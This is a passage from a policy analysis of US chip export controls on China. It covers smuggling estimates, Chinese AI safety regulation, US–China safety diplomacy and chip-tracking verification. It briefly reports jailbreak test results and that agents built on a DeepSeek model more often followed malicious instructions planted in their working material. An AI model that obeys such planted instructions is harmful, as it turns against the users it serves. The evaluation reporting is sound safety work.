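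The public statistics support only part of the total. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. A chip of this kind draws roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 220,000 would use about 0.4 gigawatts. The estimate for the remaining gigawatt or so depends on earlier years, other routes and the private model. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest flow is re-exports from the United States, which these figures do not include.

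In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an independent analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. This estimate is compatible with that of Nanos and colleagues because it covers only one route over two years, before the surge they report for 2026.

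Nvidia has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. For Nvidia, this is nearly defensible, because at the same rate of power use, 1.5 gigawatts would be 750,000 to a million chips, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold or will make in 2025 and 2026. But for China, that many chips would match or exceed Huawei's entire 2026 output, measured in compute. Nobody outside the trade can measure the flow much more precisely until chips can report their own location.

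Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, the November rule could hurt Chinese developers more than any rule since October 2023. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries in the rule, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The rule is likely to remove rented compute more easily than smuggled compute, because the operators of rented chips are known companies with contracts and bank loans. This also makes rented chips the easiest part of China's compute for outsiders to count.

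### Models a few months apart

Chinese AI models lag much less than Chinese chips do. China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best American ones, according to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. They still trail on some tests but cost far less to use.

Other measures express the gap as a difference in test scores. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 per cent by October. These percentages do not convert into months, since a few points at the top of a test may take a long time to gain. They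 also cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may not release its strongest models.

Chinese developers have a tenth of the world's compute but remain close to their American rivals. They have become more efficient, partly out of necessity. American agencies also point to distillation, which means training on the output of another model. They accuse six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, but analysts she cites do not think it explains everything. Where distillation does explain the small gap, the gap is a poor measure of independence, because a developer that learns from a rival's model depends on the rival to advance first.

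Smuggled and rented chips make it hard to say what the controls would have achieved if they had closed off these sources. The gap in model quality also doesn't measure how much a country can do with its models. A company short of chips can train one good model, but it can run fewer experiments, serve fewer users and operate fewer AI agents at once. The controls have probably held back the scale of Chinese AI much more than the quality of its best models.

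### How much self-reliance came from denial

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to almost nothing. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market. American rules started this large shift of customers, and Beijing continued it by telling companies to avoid Nvidia's chips in China, even when Washington was willing to license some of them.

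China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls. The government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019, with about 204 billion. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, also traces China's domestic chip production to years before the AI boom. India's reactor design of 1974 similarly predated the withdrawal of its suppliers.

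China set up a third chip fund in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan. It is almost 70 per cent larger than the second, which was almost 50 per cent larger than the first. The controls may explain the faster growth, but AI had also become far more valuable, and the government might have spent more for that reason alone. Comparisons of China's spending before and after October 2022 are also imperfect, because the United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

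The research budgets and patents of listed Chinese firms are weak evidence of the effects of denial. The United States lists firms largely because they are already advanced, and Beijing has reason to subsidise listed firms. A firm's patents could therefore rise after listing whether or not denial caused the increase, and patents do not show that a firm can make working chips. A convincing study would have to compare listed firms with similar unlisted ones, but Huawei has no close unlisted counterpart.

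Particular products give clearer evidence. High-bandwidth memory resembles the Zircaloy tubing that Pakistan learned to make for its Karachi reactor. Huawei used South Korean memory while it could get it. The United States restricted the supply in December 2024, and Chinese makers are now expanding production far faster than before. Without the restrictions, Chinese makers would probably still have entered this very profitable market eventually, but Huawei would have had little reason to buy their inferior memory.

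Software is another case. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, failed to complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. It tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers several stages, from the costly first pass over trillions of words to much lighter later adjustments, and that Huawei did not say which stages its chips handled. The V4 release therefore shows progress, but it does not show that a leading Chinese model can do without Nvidia.

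### Chips as a constraint and denial as a subsidy

McGuire makes the best case that chips are still China's main constraint. He thinks China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and lacks only computing power. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, so a country whose supply grows more slowly falls further behind. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times more chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. But three million H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could make before 2028 or 2029.

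A year later, his production forecasts look sound. Huawei is making more chips than his central estimate assumed, but they are less powerful, and its output as a share of Nvidia's is about what he expected. His other forecast, that China would close the gap in models much faster if it received H200s in large numbers, is less convincing because the gap narrowed even though few H200s arrived.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls are building up his competitors. In an April 2026 interview quoted in Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026), he compared them to the policies that he says drove American telecommunications companies out of most of the world. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the mechanism he fears is real, and Epoch AI also describes it, though it expects Huawei to stay far behind. Nvidia's software became good because leading AI companies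 used it heavily and exposed its faults. Export controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, so Huawei now gets that feedback. Hugging Face reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some, and thinks that AI development worldwide could come to centre on China.

But Huawei's advantage depends on its customers having no alternative. The orders for two million H200s show that Chinese companies would have gone back to Nvidia if both governments had let them. Epoch AI observes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

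Much of this disagreement goes away when controls on chips are considered separately from controls on the machines and memory needed to make them. A ban on finished Nvidia chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, while a ban on lithography machines and memory stops Huawei from supplying them. A government that wanted to keep China dependent would sell it somewhat outdated chips and refuse it the machines, which is close to what the United States has tried since December 2025. The drawback is that China gets more compute in the meantime, and American customers may get less. IFP calculates that each H200 made for export displaces newer Nvidia chips with 1.7 times its processing performance.

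That policy also depended on China buying the chips, and Beijing mostly declined. McGuire thought its earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That was a reasonable view in December 2025, but Beijing kept limiting purchases after Washington offered a far better chip. It seems to have decided to accept a few years with less compute in order to build its own chip industry.

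China could take a long time to catch up with Nvidia. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for China, the country makes 18 times more wafers for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That output would still be several times all the AI compute China has today, and Huawei would not need anyone's licence to produce it.

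## China's AI safety rules and its place in international arrangements

The best Chinese AI models are only a few months behind the best American ones, so an accident or misuse involving one of them could do harm far outside China. Some critics of the chip controls argue that they increase this danger by driving China out of international work on AI safety. China regulates AI at home, but its binding rules mostly concern what chatbots tell the public.

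### Binding rules at home

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued China's main AI safety rules. The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022, seven months before the first broad US chip rule. Rules on synthetic images, audio and video followed in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI in August 2023. RAND notes that all three require some form of incident reporting, which few other countries had tried.

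Under the 2023 measures, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering it to the public. The regulator had registered about 300 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The measures exempt research and any system that the Chinese public cannot use, so a company can train a very capable model without seeking approval.

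A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the assessment measures. The company samples at least 4,000 items of its training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. It also asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A model could pass the assessment and still be able to help a skilled user attack a computer network.

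Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but leaves developers' duties to other rules.

### Frameworks for more dangerous models

The national AI Safety Governance Framework covers severe risks more directly. China's cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The second version discusses models that escape human control, models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and the difficulty of recalling a model once anyone can download it. It recommends grading risks and leaving final decisions to people. The framework is guidance and sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

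Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, published a more specific framework in July 2025. It sets two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line, for each of several dangers, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and self-replication. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses the red line, its developer should stop developing or deploying it. The framework resembles the safety policies of the leading American companies, but the laboratory cannot impose it on other developers.

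The laboratory tested recent American and Chinese models against these thresholds and found that none had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyber attacks. It could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results are no longer reassuring, but they show that a Chinese institution can run such tests and is willing to publish them.

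### What developers publish

Leading American developers usually publish a long document with each major model, including tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into networks. Chinese developers have published much less. DeepSeek added a detailed safety section when it described its R1 model in Nature in September 2025, but the section mainly covered tests of whether the model refused harmful requests. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks in 2025, and none was Chinese.

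The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had independent experts grade eight companies on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta, and Alibaba received a D−. Most of the gap was between the top three American companies and the other five. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage because they submit some of their test results to a regulator that does not release them.

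The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When its staff used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

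CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so it had some interest in the result. Part of the difference may also come from the openness of DeepSeek's models, which CAISI downloaded and ran on its own servers without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. In a smaller test by the American company Cisco in January 2025, R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts, but Meta's downloadable Llama model failed to block 96 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86 per cent.

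The chip controls do not explain these gaps well. Testing a finished model takes a tiny share of the compute needed to train it, and Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek. A company short of compute might still do less safety work to keep up, but Chinese law and commercial habit seem to matter more. A Chinese company must show the regulator that its chatbot avoids forbidden topics, but nobody requires it to test whether the chatbot would help with weapons.

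### Summits and institutes

China attended the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and signed its declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The next day, a smaller group of governments and companies reached an agreement there on testing new models, but China did not join it.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the European Union supported. But Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed company commitments there to define thresholds for severe risks and say what it would do if a model reached them. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments.

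China signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. Around the same time, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing universities and laboratories rather than a new agency, so a foreign institute that wants to run a joint test still has to find the right partner within it.

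The association is not part of the international network of AI safety institutes. The US government convened the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine other members, all American partners. China had no equivalent body at the time, and Washington did not plan the network with China in mind.

China has meanwhile promoted its own arrangements. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasizes helping developing countries use AI at least as much as preventing accidents. China also prefers to work through the United Nations, where most members are developing countries and the United States has less control over the agenda.

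That preference may help explain China's absence from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, whose signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. Only six countries and ten companies signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, whose access to chips nobody has restricted, also stayed out. Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal suits China's stated position better than the Paris Call does.

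### Did the chip controls push China out?

If the controls had driven China away, it should have withdrawn after the United States tightened them. The dates mostly show the opposite.

| US measure | Next Chinese step on AI safety |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first broad chip rule | August 2023: measures on generative AI |
| October 2023: rule extended to the A800 and H800 | November 2023: signs the Bletchley declaration |
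| December 2024: limits on high-bandwidth memory | December 2024: 17 developers sign safety commitments |
| January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule | February 2025: signs the Paris statement and launches its safety association |
| April 2025: licences required for the H20 | July 2025: proposes a world AI organisation |
| November 2026: limits on remote use of chips | November 2026: agrees with the US on human control of military AI |

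The table shows that controls did not prevent these steps, but not that controls encouraged them, since the steps took months to prepare. China refused to sign in Seoul seven months after the October 2023 rule, but it had signed at Bletchley only two weeks after that rule.

China tends to give its reasons when it breaks off talks in protest. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not publicly cited chip controls as a reason for leaving an AI safety arrangement.

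But Chinese officials do connect the two subjects. On 18 October 2023, the day after the United States announced its second chip rule, President Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" in the AI supply chain. He must have prepared it before the announcement, so he was objecting to the earlier controls. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI, in Geneva, and China used them to protest against American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office. When Li proposed the world organisation in 2025, he named a shortage of chips among the obstacles to AI development.

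*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also accepts that the chip controls have affected cooperation between the two governments. The controls' most likely effect is to use up time and goodwill in meetings that could have dealt with safety.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His complaint concerns how much he can train, and is little evidence of whether he would let outsiders test his models.

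The case for blaming US policy is stronger for particular organisations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, eight months after Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The department said both were helping China's military. Published research is exempt, but Americans need a licence to send unpublished test software to a listed organisation. The department may have been right about the military links, but the listings made two of the most willing Chinese partners harder to work with.

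The scientists held another of the dialogues in Shanghai in July 2025. Academic ties are also much stronger than official ones. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-write AI safety papers with Americans, and that it still ranked first in their latest complete data.

### What the presidents agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American version uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

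Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the Shenzhen meeting the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after a warning. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that an embarrassing incident is too small to report.

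The clearest result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's account does not define "major" or say how compliance would be checked, and a government could comply by keeping one officer who approves whatever the software recommends.

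Trump and Xi did not agree on rules for civilian AI. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September Trump had already said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. For now, then, American reluctance limits what the two countries can agree on at least as much as Chinese reluctance does.

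### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

Supporters of the controls sometimes argue that they give the United States something to trade for Chinese concessions on safety. China wants the controls eased. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, judged after the May meeting that Beijing was trying to prevent new ones. Trade negotiators could strike such a deal, because the two governments have discussed AI within their trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

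But the United States has so far traded chips for other things. When it agreed in July 2025 to license the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets. That November the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new limits on rare-earth exports. In return for allowing H200 sales, Trump asked for a quarter of the revenue. None of these deals included a Chinese promise on AI safety.

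China also made its promises on safety without any easing of the chip controls. The United States announced its limits on remote computing only days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips were still unresolved after the meeting, and Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. He also said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, which suggests that Washington prefers to keep the two subjects separate.

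The H200 has also lost much of its value as a bargaining tool because Beijing has been limiting purchases of it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease its limits on high-bandwidth memory, which is what Huawei lacks most. Easing them might persuade China to make a serious commitment on safety, such as outside testing of its largest models. It would also speed up China's domestic chip production and make the country less dependent on American decisions, so the United States could make that trade only once.

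Xi presents the restrictions themselves as the obstacle. In September he told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). This could be an opening position for a trade of chips for safety commitments. So far, though, China has accepted talks, an incident channel and a principle about weapons, all of which require little of it. Nobody has tested whether it would accept inspection in return for chips.

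### Sharing safety methods without sharing capability

The two governments now plan to exchange testing practices, but many methods that make an AI system safer also make it more useful. A similar problem stopped American scientists from helping China with warhead safety.

RAND gives three examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model attacks computer networks can also be used to train models to attack them. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers short of chips.

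Bucknall and colleagues identify two more risks of cooperation. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can reveal secrets about the weapons, and a partner could hide a back door in shared software. The United States and China could each suspect the other of planting one. A Chinese developer would have as much reason to distrust test software from an American agency as Pakistan did to distrust American locks.

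Their answer is to choose the subject carefully. They think the areas that suit rivals best are shared procedures for safety work and research on how to verify agreements about AI. RAND is more cautious and would avoid technical matters altogether for now. It suggests discussing how to manage risks, which capabilities should count as red lines, and how to report incidents, where Americans could learn from China's experience.

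Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish between pursuing a shared goal in parallel and working on it jointly. In testing, two governments can agree that every developer should check whether a model gives help with biological weapons before releasing it, and agree on who should review the results and what score should stop a release. Each can then write its own questions and keep them secret, so little dangerous knowledge would cross the border, as with the idea of warhead locks in the 1960s.

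One objection is that even this kind of help could increase danger. If Chinese AI became more reliable, China's armed forces might use it more widely, including where it is still not reliable enough. RAND compares this with the American worry about giving Pakistan warhead locks. This concern is reasonable for methods that make military systems dependable, but much weaker for a rule that companies should check whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen, because passing that check does not make an army more willing to rely on the chatbot.

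Another objection is that China could use the information to catch up. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods themselves eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. That is a good reason to protect unpublished training methods, but not to withhold safety research that American companies already publish, or advice on protecting downloadable models, because people all over the world, including in the United States, use the Chinese ones.

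Finally, shared procedures depend on trust. A Chinese developer could adopt an American testing procedure and report that its model had passed without running the tests, and an American company could do the same. Bucknall and colleagues favour joint research on verification partly because each side would gain from methods that both could trust.

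## Verifying AI agreements when a state makes its own chips

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start from the chips. Software is easy to copy and hide, but the chips needed to train a leading model come from a few factories and are usually housed together in large data centres that have their own cooling plants and use a lot of electricity. If governments agreed to limit the compute used to train any one model, inspectors could find out who owned enough chips to break the limit and monitor those chips.

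AI chip production is more concentrated than the production of nuclear dual-use items. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

Nobody yet inspects AI development to verify an international agreement, because governments have not agreed on any limit to inspect. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to enforce US export controls and treats international AI agreements as a possible later use for them. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks on chip use inside declared data centres, but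 no government has taken it up.

### Registers, locations, inspections and records

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. Without one, an inspector who finds 5,000 chips in a data centre cannot tell whether another 3,000 are missing. No international register exists. BIS, the US export control agency, knows from licence applications and export filings what companies have shipped, but not where the chips are now. It requires only foreign data centres that hold a special authorisation to keep inventories and report twice a year.

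Outsiders can identify who owns most advanced AI chips, but not where most of them are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. The data attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 per cent of the chips to specific data centres, partly because it looked only for large ones.

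Location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip replies with a code only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 km away. A chip declared in Singapore but running in Beijing could not answer a Singapore server that quickly, because the round trip of about 9,000 km takes at least 45 milliseconds. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look further away. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with an unusually fast private line could make the chip look nearer than it is, and that anyone who took over the server could fake the result.

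Researchers have shown that a basic version of location verification works on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers at most $12.5 million a year, a tiny sum beside Nvidia's profits. Nvidia has built its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, and announced on 30 November 2026 that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date and that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring warehouses apart. The tool covers 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the world's stock, and a chip that is switched off or in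 a crate cannot respond to it.

Inspecting a data centre is the most familiar method. BIS already visits some foreign buyers to check that exported goods are where they should be. For chips, inspectors would compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register. Dummy servers might fool such a check. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of illegally shipping servers to China and replacing them with dummies that carried copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment actually runs. They also suggest picking chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy, which nobody does yet.

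Visits also have to come with little warning. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever done so. Demanding such an inspection may be too provocative.

Counting a company's chips shows how much computing it could do, but inspectors would need training records to check what it did with them. Developers already save copies of an unfinished model at intervals during training for their own use. An inspector could choose one interval, rerun the training from the first copy with the same data, and check whether the result matched the next copy. The inspector could also add up the declared work to look for gaps. If a site with 10,000 chips had records for only 60 of the past 90 days, the company would have to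 explain the other 30. Researchers have proposed ways to let outsiders check the saved copies without exposing trade secrets, but these methods are not ready for inspectors to use.

### How small a data centre inspectors could find

These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on watching known chips than on finding hidden ones. They think satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study with few small sites in its sample, so intelligence agencies may be able to spot smaller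 centres, but a state that tried hard to hide a larger one might succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Whether this matters depends on the limit in the agreement, and the proposals set very different limits. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, but training typically achieves perhaps a third of that. At the slower rate, 10,000 H100s would need about nine years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the highest limit in the proposals, but only about five weeks to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 1,000 H100s in an ordinary-looking building could also reach in five weeks. A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, and any limit has to fall over time as developers learn to do more with less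 compute.

Research is even harder to monitor. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the techniques with less compute than eight H100s provide.

### When the chips are made at home

The verification methods that work best today depend on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips, for example, relies on customs records. A chip that SMIC makes in China for Huawei to sell to a Chinese company never crosses a border, so it does not appear in those records. Analysts can estimate China's output from the number of memory chips it can get or the size of its factories, but an estimate with a wide margin of error is a poor basis for accusing anyone of cheating. The IAEA had the same problem at Karachi, where it could no longer account for the reactor's fuel once Pakistan made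 its own.

Inspectors would therefore have to start counting in the factory. The number of good chips depends on the number of silicon wafers, the number of dies on each wafer and the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Chipmakers keep their yields secret, and yields are easy to understate. Suppose a hypothetical factory processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each, and half the dies work, so it makes 300,000 good dies. If it declares a yield of 40 per cent, it can hide 60,000 of them, enough for 30,000 chips a month if each chip uses two. Inspectors could catch this by counting the scrapped dies or by comparing the number of dies with the amount of high-bandwidth memory the packaging plant used, but only if China let them into both plants.

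A known factory with false records is a likelier problem than a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could now hide a factory capable of making leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Such a factory would also be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. To deal with false records, Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. The United States has enough influence over TSMC to ask for tracking there, but it has none over SMIC, so tracking at SMIC would need China's consent.

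Domestically made chips also lack foreign-designed reporting features. The United States can make Nvidia add a location check to the chips it exports, but it cannot make Huawei do so. If Huawei added one under an agreement, American inspectors would have to trust a security feature designed by a company they regard as close to the Chinese state. China would have the same problem with Nvidia chips in American data centres. Equipment outside the chips, such as sealed cameras, power meters and network cable monitors, would avoid some of this distrust because both sides could examine it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such equipment could cover every case, and they do not address how the United States and China would check each other.

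### Suspected back doors

China already distrusts the reporting features in American chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to license sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features and claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches.

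Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, but its objection has some substance. A location check needs only a short coded reply, but the buyer cannot easily confirm that the chip's software does nothing else, and the supplier usually controls the updates. In the United States, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also warns that the features could weaken the security of the systems that the chips run, including those of American allies. Letting both governments examine the code might address much of this concern, though Nvidia would have to reveal more than it normally does.

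### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a congressman who backs the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

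The committee's version is weaker than its purpose suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that on-site audits are only one of several options the department may choose from, and that the text calls them "periodic" when they should be random. The department would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the quoted text supports these points.

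The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two others to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell range, and the MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines.

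Under these bills, tracking would mainly help enforce denial. If tracking showed a Blackwell chip in China, that would be evidence of smuggling. None of the three bills offers China more chips in return for letting inspectors see them.

### An invented example

Denial and tracked sales can be compared by how they change a country's total compute and its uninspected compute, the part that outside inspectors could not count or monitor. The figures below are invented, and each unit could stand for 10,000 chips.

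| Policy | Tracked imports | Domestic chips | Smuggled chips | Total | Uninspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale with tracking | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Denial, strong domestic industry | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Denial, weak domestic industry | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

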